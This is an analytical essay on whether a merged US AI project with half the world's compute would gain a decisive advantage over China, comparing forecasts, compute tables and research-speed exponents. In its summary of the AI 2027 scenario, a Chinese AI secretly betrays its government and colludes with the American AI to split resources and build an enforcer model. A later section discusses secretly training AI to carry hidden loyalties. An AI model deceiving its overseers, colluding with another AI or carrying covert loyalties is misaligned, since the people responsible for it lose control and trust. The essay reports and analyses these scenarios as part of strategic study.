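The threshold is 50% because the countries left out can trade with each other. If the United States kept its current share of about 25% of world output and stopped trading, the countries producing the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. With more than half of world output, the United States would win even against everyone else combined. Forethought thinks this could work only if the leader also made a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology.

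The argument doesn't apply well to chips. Whatever share of compute a project starts with, its share drifts toward the fraction of new chips it gets, so holding 51% doesn't make the share grow. The labs outside a merger also wouldn't automatically form a bloc, because they keep their methods secret from each other.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, models a leader and a follower whose gaps in technology, use of AI and hardware affect one another. In the model, any lead grows exponentially if better AI leads to wider use, and wider use to better AI, faster than the follower can copy, but even a large lead shrinks if copying is faster. Sytsma therefore rejects the idea that dominance begins when one metric crosses a threshold. The report uses a 100-fold income gap only as a benchmark for sorting simulations.

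About 80% of those simulations ended in divergence, but this isn't an estimate of how likely divergence is. One input measures how strongly a technology lead reinforces itself, and Sytsma sampled it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any positive value makes the model diverge, so this choice of range alone guaranteed divergence in about 62% of the runs.

Other writers give figures without arguing that they are decisive. Kokotajlo and colleagues give their merged project 50% of the world's compute because they think that is how much it could integrate. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its chip controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic hopes this would help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but says the competition has no finish line. Anthropic also has an interest in these controls because they would hold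 back Chinese labs that compete with it.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could come to dominate even if AI progressed gradually. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments had an important flaw. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, expects access to compute to play "a decisive role" in whether the United States leads in AI, which is a much weaker claim than Kokotajlo's.

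| Source | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | More than 50% of world GDP | Argued from a growth model |
| Sytsma | 100-fold income gap | Chosen to sort simulations |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 50% of world compute, five times China's | Assumed in a scenario |
| Anthropic | 11 times China's compute | Cited from another study, not offered as a threshold |

### More than half of the world's compute

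There is no established threshold for a decisive share, but half of the world's compute is a natural test because rivals could not have more even if they combined. The merged labs would have fallen short of half at the end of 2025, when the likely range for their share reached only 47%. By the end of 2026 they would be close, with 42% to 50%.

A merged project could reach half of the world's AI compute without taking every US-owned chip. At the end of 2025, the labs would have needed another 1.9 million H100e to get there, or 28% of what other US owners had. A fleet merger that took a third of the other owners' chips would have commanded about 52%.

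China falls far short of a decisive share, with about 10% of the world's compute, or 15% if it could also use what its companies rent abroad.

### Several times the next largest rival

The other test compares the project with its largest single rival, which makes more sense if rivals don't combine. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind, and Epoch AI isn't sure OpenAI was ahead. With OpenAI at its central estimate and DeepMind anywhere in its 90% interval, the ratio ranges from 0.7 to 1.7.

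| Leader, end of 2025 | Million H100e | Rival | Million H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, no merger | 1.74 | Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.1 |
| Lab merger | 6.1 | Half of China's compute | 1.0 | 6 |
| Lab merger | 6.1 | All of China's compute | 1.6–2.0 | 3–4 |
| Lab merger | 6.1 | New US lab with a third of other US-owned chips | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Fleet merger | 13 | Half of China's compute | 1.0 | 13 |
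| Fleet merger | 13 | All of China's compute | 1.6–2.0 | 6.5–8 |
| Pooled China | 1.6–2.0 | OpenAI, no merger | 1.74 | 0.9–1.1 |

Half of China's compute is about 5% of all the AI chips sold by then. If a Chinese project of that size were the largest rival after a lab merger, the merger would have raised the ratio of the leader's compute to its largest rival's from 1.1 to about 6. Most of the increase comes from the merger making the leader 3.5 times as large, and the remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from the Chinese project being smaller than DeepMind, the previous largest rival. If China responded by pooling all its compute, the ratio would be only 3 or 4.

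The gap with China has probably widened since. At the end of 2026, the merged labs would have about six times as much compute as all of China, and a fleet merger would have about ten times as much. OpenAI alone is on course to have more than twice as much as a fully pooled China.

### A new rival at home

A lab merger would leave about 6.9 million H100e with other US owners, more than the project would have. The five hyperscalers would hold over 5.5 million of those. Google alone would give up the chips that DeepMind and Anthropic use and still keep about 1.5 million, nearly as many as DeepMind had before the merger.

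Google could therefore start another frontier lab if the government let it, and so could Microsoft or Amazon, which already build large models, or a startup that rented their chips. The new lab would lack the merged labs' secrets, but it could begin with an open-weight model only a few months behind the best and hire researchers who didn't want to work for the government. It might not need to take chips from existing customers, since over 40% of the compute coming into use in 2026 will probably go to someone other than the five labs.

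The government could prevent this by ordering chips before any new lab does or by persuading Congress to require licenses for frontier training. Either step would give the project some control over the cloud fleet, which a lab merger was supposed to leave alone. Without such control, the project's advantage could fall from sixfold to less than threefold within a year or two. A fleet merger avoids the problem as long as the project also controls new chip purchases.

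### What happens after the merger in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe what a fivefold compute advantage over China might achieve. In December 2027, a month after the US merger, the US project has far more chips than China's leading project but models of similar ability. This makes the scenario a useful thought experiment about compute.

By February 2028, the American AI makes algorithmic research 200 times as fast as it would be with human researchers and no AI, while the Chinese AI makes it 150 times as fast. China therefore needs four months to do what the United States does in three.

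That is a small gain from five times the compute. A ratio of 200 to 150 implies an exponent of only 0.18 for the effect of compute on research speed. The exponent might be higher, because American cyberattacks are also slowing China's progress by 40%, and it isn't clear whether the 150 includes this. If it doesn't, China's effective speed is 90, and the exponent is about 0.5. The gap might also have widened with more time. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their multipliers highly uncertain.

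The compute advantage frightens China. In December its leaders want a slowdown on both sides, and they consider going to war if they can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but neither government trusts the other and they agree on nothing. In February the US president chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose", and both countries start building robots and weapons.

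In July 2028, eight months after the merger, the Chinese AI secretly offers the American one a deal. It admits that it doesn't care about China and asks for a share of the resources in space. The American AI gets most of them because its side is stronger. The two AIs agree to design a new model to enforce the deal, and chips that can run only that model. Their governments sign a public treaty that gives each nearly everything it wanted.

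So in this scenario, 50% of the world's compute gets the United States a better bargain but doesn't let it dictate terms. The United States does come close to Bostrom's standard by 2030, when a bloodless coup topples the Chinese government and most countries join a world government under obvious US control. But this happens because China's AI has betrayed it, and a loyal one might have kept the two countries in a standoff.

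In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain never merges with its rivals, and the American and Chinese AIs still make a deal, this time at the expense of both countries. The scenario shows that people who take AI takeover very seriously didn't think half the world's compute would settle the contest with China by itself. It can't prove that 50% is too little, because its authors chose the outcome.

### Power inside the United States

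A merged project might dominate its own country long before it could dominate China. In AI 2027, a committee of technology executives and government officials, including the president, runs the project. Some members fantasize about taking over the world, and a small group could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. To prevent such secret training, every member can read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI, and the whole committee has to approve changes to the AI's rules.

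In a LessWrong post on centralizing Western AI development, Tom and Rose think hidden loyalties would be easier to install in a single project, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them. If AI then caused explosive economic growth, a group that had seized the US government might take over the world. Forethought also sees a coup as one way a country might become coordinated enough to outgrow everyone else.

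A lab merger could make such a coup easier even if the merged project had only 38% of the world's compute, because its leaders would have no rival American frontier lab, at least until a hyperscaler built one. Tom and Rose conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it concentrates power in this way, though they are very unsure.

### Better algorithms and stolen models

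China could also make up for a lack of chips with better software. Sytsma cites an estimate that software progress has recently doubled what developers can get from the same chips about every six months, or fourfold a year. China's official compute total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. Together, these rates would multiply China's effective compute by almost ten each year.

At that rate, China would take about nine months to match what a rival with six times its compute can do today, provided it learned the same methods. Against a fleet merger with 13 times its compute, it would need about 13 months. An 11-fold gap gives a similar delay, at the low end of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. These delays are long for the AI industry, but they come from very large differences in compute.

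The leader's methods do seem to spread. Anthropic estimates that the best US models are at least several months ahead of China's, and says Chinese labs have stayed this close by smuggling chips, renting chips abroad and training on the outputs of US models. It argues that better algorithms can't replace compute because discovering them takes compute. That is true of frontier labs but less true of labs that copy their methods.

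Stealing a finished model would help even more. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that if China stole OpenBrain's leading model in early 2026, its AI research would speed up by nearly 50%. With an exponent of 0.5, China would need 2.25 times as much compute to get the same speedup from chips alone. One theft could therefore shrink a sixfold advantage to the equivalent of less than threefold. In the scenario, China waits for a better model and steals it in February 2027.

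### Sabotage, Taiwan and nuclear weapons

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack first. pimpale attributes this argument to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which holds that states would use cyberattacks or even missiles against AI projects before the projects could dominate them. Data centers are fragile enough to make this plausible. With the same exponent of 0.5, an attack that slowed a project's research by 40% would do as much harm as removing 64% of its chips.

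The US share also depends on chips from Taiwan. A blockade would stop most of the project's growth, but China would still not catch up soon. At Huawei's 2026 rate of 880,000 H100e a year, China would need almost 19 years to match the 19.5 million projected for the merged labs. But if chips last only about four years, most of that American stock would be gone by the early 2030s unless factories elsewhere could replace it.

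Other allies matter too. Forethought notes that no country can make advanced chips alone, and that to do so the United States would have to rediscover everything the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and a coalition would need to pool power, land and capital. The allies in such a coalition could refuse to supply a project that was trying to dominate the world, perhaps including them.

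Nuclear weapons are the most serious obstacle, because a country that can destroy American cities after losing a war is hard to dominate. pimpale lists three ways an attacker could get around this: kill the leaders who would order retaliation, destroy every missile and submarine before launch, or protect its own population with shelters and missile defenses. Each would have to work almost perfectly the first time.

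AI might help with all of these, but the project would also need factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine undersea drones that follow every enemy nuclear submarine, and think a few thousand might be enough. Compute could speed up the drones' design, but someone would still have to build and test them, then deploy them without provoking the attack they were meant to prevent. Forethought notes that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and that China might come out ahead if advanced AI requires a massive industrial buildup. A project with 80% of the world's AI chips could still have a much smaller share of the capacity to make weapons.

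### If AI does all the research

The main reply to these objections is that compute will matter much more once AI systems do the research. Until now, talented researchers have made up for a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek's did. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this will stop when AIs do all the AI research in both countries, because a project short of chips will then be short of researchers too.

Secrets might also become easier to keep. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply because humans would no longer know the important methods. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked or embargoed it.

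If research speed became proportional to compute, a project with six times its rival's compute would do six years of the rival's research in one year, compared with about 2.4 years' worth if speed grew with the square root of compute. If each discovery also made the next one faster, a nine-month lead might be enough to develop weapons that the rival couldn't understand or copy.

This is a good argument that the exponent will rise, but a weaker one that it will reach 1, because experiments would still take time. A stolen model would also become more valuable, since whoever copied it would get the leader's whole research staff. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume fully automated research, yet give the United States a speed of only 200 against China's 150.

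Even if the reply is right, it doesn't make 50% a threshold. When feedback is strong enough, the larger project pulls away whether it starts with two or ten times its rival's compute, and a bigger ratio mainly makes that happen sooner. OpenAI's projected lead at the end of 2026 over a China that pooled all its compute might then be enough without a merger. A merger would widen that lead and remove the American competitors that are now much closer to OpenAI than China is.
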